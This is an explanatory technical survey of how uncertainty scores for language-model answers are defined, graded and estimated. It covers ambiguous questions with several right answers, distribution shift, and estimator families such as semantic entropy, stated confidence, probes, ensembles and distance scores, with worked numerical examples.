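# Uncertainty estimation in language models when questions are ambiguous and the data have shifted

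## Uncertainty scores, ambiguity and distribution shift

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by assigning probabilities to what might come next. It writes just as fluently whether or not it has the answer to a question, so a reader cannot tell from the prose whether to believe it. An uncertainty estimator is a procedure that gives the model's answer an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer deserves less trust. Some estimators compute the score from the model's own probabilities, some from how well repeated answers agree, and others ask the model how sure it is.

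Uncertainty scores are useful because a system can act on them. When the score is above some threshold, the system can abstain, look the fact up, pass the case to a person, or ask the user what the question meant. Plaut builds a research agenda on this idea in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, arguing that developers cannot foresee every situation, so an agent should recognize when it is uncertain, ask for help, and act cautiously until help comes. One person could then oversee many systems, since each would ask for help only when it needed it.

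That arrangement relies heavily on the score. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that when a model is 95 percent confident and wrong, its confidence falsely reassures people, and perhaps nobody questions the answer. A misleading score can therefore do more harm than no score, because people who know they have no warning system may still check for themselves. In the opposite error, the score flags good answers, which wastes reviewers' time and leads them to ignore it. Both errors arise in two common situations, when a question has several right answers and when users' questions differ from those developers used to train the model or test the score.

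### Predicted answers and true answers

When a model answers the same question many times, researchers group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer, and record the probability of each group. These probabilities form the predictive distribution, p. The reference distribution, p*, holds the true probabilities of the possible answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. The first asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, and p* gives insulin a probability of 1. The second asks which medication a person with type 2 diabetes should take. Metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers, so p* divides the probability among them, though not equally.

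Now charge the model a penalty of −log p(y) whenever the true answer is y, so that it pays more for answers it thought unlikely. The average penalty, with answers arriving in their true proportions, is the cross-entropy of p* and p. It splits exactly into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* || p)

The left side, −Σ p*(y) log p(y), is the total uncertainty. The entropy of the true answers, H(p*) = −Σ p*(y) log p*(y), is the aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice), which remains even when the model is perfect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p* to p, KL(p* || p) = Σ p*(y) log(p*(y)/p(y)), is the epistemic uncertainty, the model's error about the answers. It is zero only when the two distributions match.

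A small question from the datasets of Tomov and colleagues shows the arithmetic. Asked for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*, a model may say Elsa or Anna. Tomov and colleagues counted 188 mentions of the relevant fact for Elsa and 91 for Anna in English Wikipedia, which makes p* about 0.67 and 0.33. Take three imaginary models, with natural logarithms throughout:

| Model's p (Elsa, Anna) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Entropy of p itself |
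|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.33, 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The model that matches p* has no epistemic uncertainty, although its answers vary a good deal. The model that nearly always answers Elsa looks the most certain but is furthest from the reference. In use, an estimator that works from p has access only to the last column, because p* is not available. This difficulty disappears when a question has a single right answer, because H(p*) is then zero and the epistemic part reduces to −log p(correct answer). For example, a model that gives the right answer probability 0.8 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.22.

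All of this assumes a p* worth comparing with, and choosing one is a substantive decision. Wikipedia counts measure how often people write a fact down, which for the diabetes question is not the same as how often each drug is the right prescription. Tomov and colleagues defend the counts by arguing that a model can only learn what its training text contains, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution even with unlimited data.

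### Where the spread in true answers comes from

H(p*) measures how widely the true answers spread, but not why. One cause is output variability, where a clear question has several right answers. Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. Any desert animal is a correct answer, so the spread is no reason for the system to withhold one.

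Input ambiguity is different, because the question leaves something out. For example, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) observe in *Position* that the answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. They cite a count in which 56 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, had such ambiguities. For an ambiguous question, p* is a mixture with one distribution for each reading, weighted by how likely the user is to have meant it. The right response is usually to ask a clarifying question, which can narrow the readings to one.

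Some uncertainty comes from chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no added context or training data lets a model predict a fair coin flip with better than 50 percent accuracy. Next year's election is a less pure example, since polls shift the odds but do not settle the result. A user who asks who will win needs the odds, and asking them to rephrase the question would not reduce the uncertainty.

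An entropy of log 2 might come from two acceptable names, two readings of a question, or a coin flip, and each calls for a different response. Experiments differ in which of these they cover, so a good result on one does not carry over to another. Tomov and colleagues set out to study only ambiguity that no clarification can remove, while Goloburda and colleagues test output variability and input ambiguity separately and do not test chance outcomes.

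Ambiguity may also depend on which model is answering. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) separates the valid answers that exist in the world from those that a particular model can produce. If two politicians share a name, the question "Where was she born?" is ambiguous in the world. But a model whose training text mentioned only one of them can produce only one answer, and will give it without any sign of doubt.

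### What can shift

Three things can change between testing and use: the questions, their right answers, and the model that answers them.

Models can fail on inputs unlike their training data. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trains a model on a sine curve between −π and π and then queries it outside that range. The predictions there are wrong, and a good estimator gives them wider error bars. Plaut describes higher-stakes cases, including networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on those from other hospitals. People can also construct new inputs on purpose, as when they write prompts to get around a model's refusals. Sometimes the training data do not determine the right behavior. Plaut imagines a coffee-making robot that has only ever worked on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase in the way.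 Nothing it learned shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

The correct answer to a question can change while its wording stays the same. When an election changes who heads a government, p* for the question of who heads it changes but the model's p does not, so the divergence between them grows. This change is hard to detect because the question still looks familiar, so a detector of unusual inputs has no reason to flag it. EverGreenQA, which Goloburda and colleagues list among earlier benchmarks, is a dataset of such time-sensitive questions.

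The model or its prompt can also change, in which case the questions and p* stay the same but p changes. Although the data have not shifted, the practical effect is similar, because the team chose its threshold by observing how scores related to errors before the change, and that relation may no longer hold. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier research that training a model on human feedback, a routine step before release, can make its stated confidence less reliable and more inflated.

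### How to grade an uncertainty score

The commonest grade is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the wrong one has the higher uncertainty score:

AUROC = Pr(u_i > u_j, given that answer i is wrong and answer j is right)

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the scores counts, so doubling every score changes nothing.

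AUROC requires each answer to be labelled right or wrong. Epistemic uncertainty is a matter of degree, so Tomov and colleagues use the concordance statistic instead. It measures how often, in a pair of questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger KL(p* || p). It has the same scale as AUROC, with 0.5 for chance.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) more closely reflects what a deployed system does. It uses a curve that shows the average quality of the remaining answers as the most uncertain are dropped first. PRR is the area this curve gains over dropping answers at random, divided by the gain of an oracle that always drops the worst remaining answer. Random order gives 0, perfect order gives 1, and an estimator that drops the good answers first scores below 0. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve at 75 percent rejection because a system that rejects everything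 is useless.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method scores best. They also stress that calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and assigns 70 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

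The choice of target can matter more than the choice of metric. The imaginary model that answers Elsa 95 percent of the time is never wrong if the grader accepts any valid answer, because either princess is valid. There are then no errors for the uncertainty score to detect, which is what AUROC is meant to test. Measured against p*, however, the same model is the worst of the three. Someone who wants one example can ignore the mismatch with p*, but it matters to a doctor who wants to know how likely each of several diagnoses is.

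### Does the aleatoric/epistemic division hold for language?

Researchers disagree about whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are real categories or just convenient labels. Kirchhof and colleagues, the leading critics, list seven schools of thought about the two terms and show that some contradict each other in toy cases. For example, a learner might have narrowed its beliefs about a coin to two hypotheses, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if the term means the number of hypotheses left. Another school defines epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, so its value here can't be determined without knowing how much data lay nearby.

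The term "aleatoric" is also problematic, because whether error is irreducible depends on the model and its inputs. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error however much data one collects. That error is irreducible for straight lines, but a more flexible model removes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the same point with two classes that overlap on one feature but can be separated once the model receives a second.

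Aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to rise and fall together. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* cites a study by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. The example shown is an image classifier, so this is indirect evidence about language models. Language-model researchers also use the terms loosely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) has a grading model label a wrong answer "epistemic" if its reasoning sounds confident and "aleatoric" if it hedges. By the decomposition above, both errors are epistemic whenever the question has one right answer.

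The objection most specific to language is that a chatbot can ask questions. Before it asks which country the user means, the spread in Harry Potter release dates belongs to p* and counts as aleatoric, hence irreducible. Once the user answers, the spread disappears. A defender can reply that the chatbot now faces a different input, with a different p*. Kirchhof and colleagues answer that the chatbot could have asked all along, so the uncertainty was reducible from the start. They side with two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who hold that modelers use the labels only to mark which uncertainties they intend to reduce. The same argument applies even to a coin toss. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance.

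Young (2026) proves part of the complaint in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In the proof, all training examples come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. The question is about region 1, where every label equals the same hidden bit. Examples from region 0 carry no information about the bit, so even a million of them leave the uncertainty at log 2, while a single example from region 1 removes it. The standard mutual-information measure classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but none of it is epistemic under the standard definition, which is uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young concludes that "reducible" makes sense only relative to a way of getting data. The construction is also a simple model of shift to new inputs, where more of the same data does not help.

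Defenders of separating the two kinds of uncertainty argue that they call for different decisions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the distinction critical because one kind reflects variability in the data and the other reflects gaps in the model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues add that an ambiguous request calls for clarification, while a missing fact calls for retrieval or deferral, and a single combined score doesn't show which is needed. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, offers some evidence that separation helps. An agent told "find me a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts match or because the user named no size, so Matsnev prompted agents to report confidence in their action and doubt about the request separately. In simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately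 underspecified, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right times (which balances missed questions against needless ones) by 73 percent over a baseline with one confidence score, averaged across five models. However, the agents reported their own view of the request, which is not H(p*).

Some critics would replace the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and randomness in sampling text. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them to describe. They start instead from the decision to be made and a loss function that measures how bad each error would be. Squared-error loss leads to variance as the measure of uncertainty, and logarithmic loss leads to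 entropy.

Once we fix the wording of the question, the time it is asked and the reference distribution, CE = H + KL is an identity, and none of these objections affects it. Young's example is consistent with it, since p* puts all its probability on the hidden bit's actual value, p is an even split, and the divergence is log 2. The critics do refute the habit of reading "aleatoric" as "nothing can be done", which would stop a chatbot from asking the question that would help. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the terms remain useful, provided that whoever uses them defines them.

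Estimation is the harder problem. The usual Bayesian method averages over many plausible models and treats disagreement among their predictions as epistemic uncertainty. A deployed language model is a single set of weights, so, as Lin and colleagues note, the method returns an epistemic uncertainty of zero and attributes all uncertainty to noise in the data, even when it comes from a lack of knowledge.

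## Choosing an uncertainty estimator: what each kind computes and assumes

In deployment, p* is unknown, so an estimator must measure something else, such as the probability of the sentence the model wrote or how many of ten answers agree. It then relies on an assumption that relates this measurement to error. If the assumption fails, the estimator still returns a number, with no sign that anything is wrong. Knowing an estimator's assumption is therefore at least as important as knowing its formula when choosing one.

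The choice of estimator is limited first by how much access the user has to the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* distinguishes three levels: black-box access gives the user only text, gray-box access adds the probabilities of the tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time), and white-box access exposes the model's internal states. The compute an estimator needs depends mainly on how many answers the model must generate, and some estimators also need labelled examples to train on.

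### Sequence probability and token entropy

Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that a model wrote gives the probability of the whole answer y to the question x. The simplest uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of that product:

U(y) = −log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(token l | x, earlier tokens)

A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a negative log-probability score of 1.02. A ten-token answer scores 1.05 and ranks as slightly more uncertain, even though each of its tokens has probability 0.9. Dividing each score by the number of tokens reverses the order, giving 0.34 for the short answer and 0.11 for the long one. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so it ranks answers the same way.

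Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length assumes long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but it is less plausible when the right answer is typically a word or two and a long reply suggests that the model is padding or guessing.

Sequence probability also ignores how probability is distributed among the tokens the model did not choose. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, the score is the same whether the other 0.5 is on one token or split evenly among fifty. Mean token entropy computes the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at each step and averages it over the answer. The entropy at this step would be 0.69 with one alternative token and 2.65 with fifty.

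When a model is asked for Australia's capital, both scores give "the" and "Canberra" the same weight, though only "Canberra" answers the question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes two methods, MARS and TokenSAR, that raise each token's probability to a power based on how important the token is to the answer. A third method, LARS, trains a small network on labelled answers to score the tokens and their probabilities together.

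All these scores need gray-box access. The untrained ones take almost no extra computation because the model computes the probabilities anyway. They indicate errors if the model gives wrong statements lower probability than right ones, and if its uncertainty about wording is small compared with its uncertainty about facts. Differences in wording can easily break the second condition. A model split evenly between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" gives each sentence a probability of at most 0.5, even though it is certain of the fact. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which averages −log p over several sampled answers, has the same problem because it measures the spread over exact sentences.

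### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove the effect of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, then adapted it to models that return only text. Their discrete version has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, at temperature 1, the setting at which it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
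2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, so is the other.
3. Treat each group's share of the answers as its probability, and compute the entropy of those shares.

Suppose the question is the capital of Australia and the ten answers fall into groups of six (Canberra), three (Sydney) and one (Melbourne). With natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, the score is:

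−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest score that ten samples allow.

The answer the user sees usually comes from a separate run from the samples used to compute the uncertainty score. For example, in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) draw ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the score. They then grade a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most probable token.

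**How the grouping works.** A second, smaller model usually decides whether one answer entails another. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They put the question before each answer, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing about France. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but each new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each existing group, which takes at most 24 comparisons if there are three groups.

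The grouping can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into separate groups and the entropy rose, even though the answers didn't conflict.

**Versions that use token probabilities.** With gray-box access, an estimator can add up the sequence probabilities in each group in step 3 instead of counting answers. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over exact strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers into one group with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33.

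Implementations of this version share a name but weight the groups differently. Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging −log p equally over the groups. *Why Don't You Know?* weights each group by its share of the samples. If the group probabilities in the Australian example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, equal weighting gives 1.34 and weighting by share gives 0.90. A threshold chosen for one weighting is therefore wrong for the other.

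Ten sampled answers can miss meanings that the model produces less often, which makes the entropy estimate too low. McCabe and colleagues calculate that if the second most common meaning is half as probable as the most common, the third a third as probable, and so on, ten samples can be expected to miss at least one meaning when there are more than four.

They borrow a correction from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species a survey failed to find. Groups that appear only once suggest that others remain unseen, so the Good–Turing formula estimates the sample's coverage as 1 − f/n, where f is the number of groups seen once and n is the number of answers. In the Australian example coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, which implies 3/0.9, or about 3.3, groups in all. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each group's share by the coverage and then gives extra weight to groups that a sample of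 this size could easily have missed:

H = −Σ C p log(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)^n)

Here C is the coverage and p is a group's share. The correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. When all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula cannot be used, so McCabe and colleagues substitute an estimate based on how similar the answers are. The correction matters most for questions with many possible answers, because those leave the most groups unseen.

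**Longer answers.** Two paragraphs rarely agree on every statement, so Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answered each question three times. They computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the questions. This multiplies the computation by the number of claims and the number of questions per claim.

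Semantic entropy assumes that a model will give consistent answers if it has learned the correct one and varied answers if it hasn't. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim only to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They do not expect the method to catch a wrong answer that the model learned in training and repeats every time.

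The method also requires the question to have one right answer. Suppose the ten answers name drugs for type 2 diabetes instead of cities, with metformin six times, a sulfonylurea three times and a DPP-4 inhibitor once. The entropy is again 0.90, although all ten answers are plausible.

Semantic entropy estimates the entropy of p. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for a single model, this entropy is exactly the aleatoric term of the Bayesian formula. People nevertheless use semantic entropy to detect missing knowledge, because any spread in p must be the model's own error when only one answer is right. But a model can also be wrong without any spread.

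### Other measures of agreement

The simplest alternative is to count the groups, which gives 3 for the Australian example. Counting ignores group sizes, so a split of eight, one and one scores the same as a split of six, three and one.

Several measures avoid hard groups and start from a table of similarities, with an entry s between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers. Three of the consistency scores in *Why Don't You Know?* summarize the whole table:

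- The degree-matrix score is one minus the average of all the entries. If answers in the same group have similarity 1 and all others 0, the Australian example gives 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54.
- The sum-of-eigenvalues score treats the answers as points in a network, with similarities as the strengths of their links. With clear-cut groups it equals the number of groups, here 3. With partial similarities it can fall between whole numbers.
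- Eccentricity uses the same network to place the answers in a low-dimensional space and measures how far they scatter around their center.

Kernel language entropy also uses graded similarities, but computes an entropy directly from the table. McCabe and colleagues warn that such refinements are harder to interpret and add settings to choose.

Like semantic entropy, these scores apply to the question as a whole, so they do not change with the answer that the system shows. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses "uncertainty" for this spread over all possible answers and "confidence" for the probability of one particular answer. In the Australian example, semantic entropy is 0.90 whether the system shows Canberra or Melbourne. A score based on one answer's average dissimilarity to the other nine gives 0.44 for Canberra, 0.78 for Sydney and 1 for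 Melbourne. If the system might show a randomly sampled answer, a score for that answer is more useful.

Most of these methods repeat the same prompt. Self-Detection, which appears in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, instead paraphrases the question five times and computes the entropy of the grouped replies. It therefore also detects answers that depend on how the user phrased the question. However, a paraphrase may change the question's meaning, particularly when the original was unclear.

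Agreement measures work with black-box access if another model can compare the answers. Their main drawback is that they require generating perhaps ten extra answers to every question. Like semantic entropy, they all assume that knowledge of an answer leads the model to repeat it across samples.

### Hybrids of probability and agreement

Sequence probability doesn't account for what else the model might have said. Discrete semantic entropy does, but it doesn't use the probability of each answer. Hybrid estimators, such as semantic entropy with token probabilities, use both kinds of information.

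Semantic density asks how much of the probability lies close in meaning to the answer that the system shows. In the version in *Why Don't You Know?*, the shown answer g is the greedy one, which the model writes by taking the most probable token at each step. An entailment model compares each distinct sampled answer i with g and returns the probabilities that the two contradict each other or are merely unrelated. The distance between them is the probability of contradiction plus half the probability of neutrality, and the closeness k is 1 minus that distance, or zero if this is negative. With q for an answer's length-normalized probability,

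density = (q_g + Σ q_i k_i) / (q_g + Σ q_i)

and the uncertainty score is minus the density. Suppose the shown answer is "Canberra", with q = 0.8. A sampled paraphrase has q = 0.7 and closeness 1, and "Sydney" has q = 0.5 and closeness 0. The density is (0.8 + 0.7)/(0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.75. Because the sum runs over distinct texts, a sentence that the model produced six times counts once, and its probability does the work that its frequency does in discrete semantic entropy.

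CoCoA, another hybrid, multiplies a probability-based score for the shown answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. If "Canberra" has a sequence-probability score of 1.02 and four of ten samples disagree with it, the product is 1.02 × 0.4, or about 0.41. If all ten agree, the product is zero however improbable the answer was, which is harmful when the model repeats a mistake.

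Hybrid estimators take as much compute as sampling and also need token probabilities. Combining the two signals helps if they fail on different questions. But both can fail when a question has several right answers, because this lowers the probability of each answer and makes the samples disagree.

### Stated confidence and P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), which uses a language model to evaluate its own answer. After the model answers a question, a second prompt gives it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True", and 1 − P(True) is the uncertainty score. In one variant, the second prompt also lists several other answers sampled from the model for comparison.

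Stated confidence needs only text. The model writes down a probability, as in "0.8", and the system reads it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, set out the main ways to ask:

- In a one-stage prompt, the model gives its answer and its confidence in the same reply. In a two-stage prompt it answers first, and a follow-up asks for the probability that the answer is correct.
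- A top-k prompt asks for several guesses with a probability for each, and the system uses the most probable guess.
- A verbal scale offers phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted these to numbers in two ways, from a survey of what 123 people took the phrases to mean and from how often each phrase accompanied a right answer on a separate set of questions.

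Current comparisons such as *Why Don't You Know?* use the two-stage form because it can score an answer the model has already written, so every method scores the same text.

The access labels in surveys need some care. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* lists both P(True) and semantic density as black-box methods, yet both formulas use token probabilities. Tian and colleagues estimated P(True) without them by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting the share of "True" replies, which takes many extra queries instead of one. BS Detector, another method in the survey, needs only black-box access. It takes a weighted average of how well sampled answers agree and whether the model calls its answer correct, incorrect or uncertain.

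These scores depend on the model's verdict being more favorable when the answer is right. The verdict comes from the same weights as the answer, so a false belief that produced the answer can also lead the model to endorse it. Kadavath and colleagues note that the model in their setup cannot distinguish text it wrote from text somebody else supplied. P(True) is therefore a judgment about a claim and does not directly measure the model's uncertainty when it wrote the answer.

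Estimating the probability that an answer is correct has an advantage when a question has several right answers. These probabilities don't have to sum to 1, unlike those in p, so a model asked for a princess in *Frozen* can correctly state a probability of 1 for Elsa and 1 for Anna. Unclear questions are harder to handle, because whether an answer is correct depends on what the user meant.

### Probes and trained confidence heads

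As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, h, and predicts whether the answer is wrong. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression:

probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. SAPLMA, an early example in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trains a small neural network in the same way on the hidden states of true and false sentences.

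Probes differ in what developers train them to predict. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output, called a confidence head, to the model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each training question, they sampled many answers from the model and used the fraction that were right as the target, so a question the model gets right six times in ten has a target of 0.6. The head computes its score at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer, so a system can use the score to decide whether to look something up first.

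*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict from one hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training requires about ten sampled answers per question but no human labels, and the trained probe needs no sampling. Such a probe can at best reproduce semantic entropy, which misses errors the model repeats across samples and gives high scores to questions with several right answers.

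For other probes, the labels determine how having several right answers affects the score, so the labels should be checked before the probe. If the grader accepts only one reference answer, valid alternatives are labeled as errors in the training data and the probe learns to flag them, whereas if it accepts every valid answer, the probe may learn that variety is harmless.

Running a probe takes very little compute, but training one requires white-box access and usually labelled answers. The link between hidden states and errors must also hold beyond the training set, since supervised detectors, as Farquhar and colleagues note, assume that future questions preserve the patterns in their examples. Kadavath and colleagues worry that a head trained on P(IK) might learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether this particular model knows the answer. General difficulty is a good guide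 to what the model knows on ordinary trivia, but not on an easy question about something the model never encountered. A change of model is also a form of shift for a probe, because a new version has different hidden states.

### Ensembles and mutual information

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. If they disagree, at least some of them are wrong about the answer's probabilities. As Gillis and Trappenberg explain, the standard score is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which for M models is approximately:

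MI = H(average of the models' p) − average of the models' H(p)

The first term is the total spread and the second is the spread that the models have individually, so the difference comes from disagreement. Three pairs of models choosing between two answers show how it behaves:

| Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
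| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Semantic entropy applied to the averaged predictions would give all three pairs the same score. Mutual information is the only basic estimator whose formula excludes spread that both models share, so it distinguishes that spread from confident disagreement. If two right answers are equally common and both models have learned this, as in the middle row, mutual information is correctly zero.

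The last row illustrates a criticism that Gillis and Trappenberg attribute to Wimmer and colleagues. Models that each spread probability over many answers get a low score even though their most probable answers differ. A proposed alternative averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over every pair of models. It reacts more strongly to disagreement, but it can grow without limit when one model gives almost no probability to an answer that another model rates as highly probable.

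The main obstacle to using ensembles is computation, since M models take M times as much to train and run. For free text, the system must also sample answers from each model and group them all together, so that the models' distributions cover the same set of meanings. Five models with ten samples each require fifty generations per question. Huang and colleagues conclude that full ensembles of large language models are applicable mainly in theory.

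Some methods use less compute than an ensemble of separately trained models by making variants of one model. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run. Batch ensembles share one set of "slow" weights and give each member a small set of "fast" weights that modify them. Both methods need access to the weights, and their variants can differ less from one another than separately trained models can.

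Mutual information indicates error if the models in an ensemble agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree where the data don't. But models trained on the same text may share its mistakes and gaps. If they all learned that the same former prime minister is still in office, they agree on the wrong answer and their mutual information is zero.

### Distance from familiar data

Density and distance scores measure whether the input resembles data that the model has handled before. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance. The user collects hidden states from a reference set of questions, computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scores a new hidden state h by:

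d(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The covariance matrix measures how much the reference states vary in each direction, and dividing by it means that a departure increases the distance more in directions where they vary less. For example, if a hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25, a point 2 units from the mean along the first has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while a point 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

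Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and Σ has no inverse unless the reference set has more examples than dimensions. *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (Wang, Moktar and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions from LM-Polygraph, an open-source collection of uncertainty estimators. One is the Mahalanobis distance on states from the decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer. The other, robust density estimation, reduces the number of dimensions, then estimates the covariance in a way that is less sensitive to outliers.

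Both need white-box access and a reference set but no labels, and they take little compute once the covariance is fitted. Choosing the reference set is harder for language models than for the image classifiers on which these scores were developed. Huang and colleagues observe that the training data of large language models are either unknown or too vast to search, so it is hard to confirm that a given fact is not in them. In practice, "familiar" means close to whatever sample the user chose, such as the questions from a fine-tuning run. A question can be far from that sample and still be about something the model knows well.

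The score indicates error only if unfamiliar questions are the ones the model gets wrong. It is a natural candidate for detecting new kinds of question, but is little help with familiar questions whose answers are outdated. It also doesn't account for ambiguity, so a common but unclear question looks as familiar as a clear one.

### Matching the estimator to the use

When only the model's text output is available, the practical options are agreement among samples and stated confidence, and stated confidence needs much less computation. Access to token probabilities also allows single-answer scores and hybrid methods. A team that runs its own model can also use probes or distance scores, which add little delay but depend on a training or reference set that the team must keep up to date. Conformal prediction needs one of these scores as input and can turn it into a rule with a guaranteed error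 rate, as long as the calibration questions represent those in use.

More than one estimator is usually feasible with the available model access and compute. The choice then depends on whether ambiguous questions or shifted data are more likely to violate each estimator's assumption.

| Family | Input | Assumption | Condition that threatens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, token entropy | One answer with token probabilities | Wrong statements get lower probability than right ones | Both: valid answers divide the probability, and on unfamiliar questions a wrong answer may be probable |
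| Semantic entropy, other agreement measures | About ten answers, text only | A model that knows repeats itself; one that does not know varies | Both: valid answers vary, and the model may repeat one reading of an unclear question or an outdated fact |
| Hybrids | About ten answers with token probabilities | Probability and agreement fail on different questions | Both: valid answers upset the two signals together, and so does a confidently repeated error |
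| Stated confidence, P(True) | One answer and a follow-up prompt | The model's verdict is more favorable when the answer is right | Both: "correct" is undefined for an unclear question, and a knowledge gap can affect answer and verdict alike |
| Probes, confidence heads | Hidden states and training targets | The learned link between states and errors holds for new questions | Mainly shift; ambiguity too if the targets treat valid variety as error |
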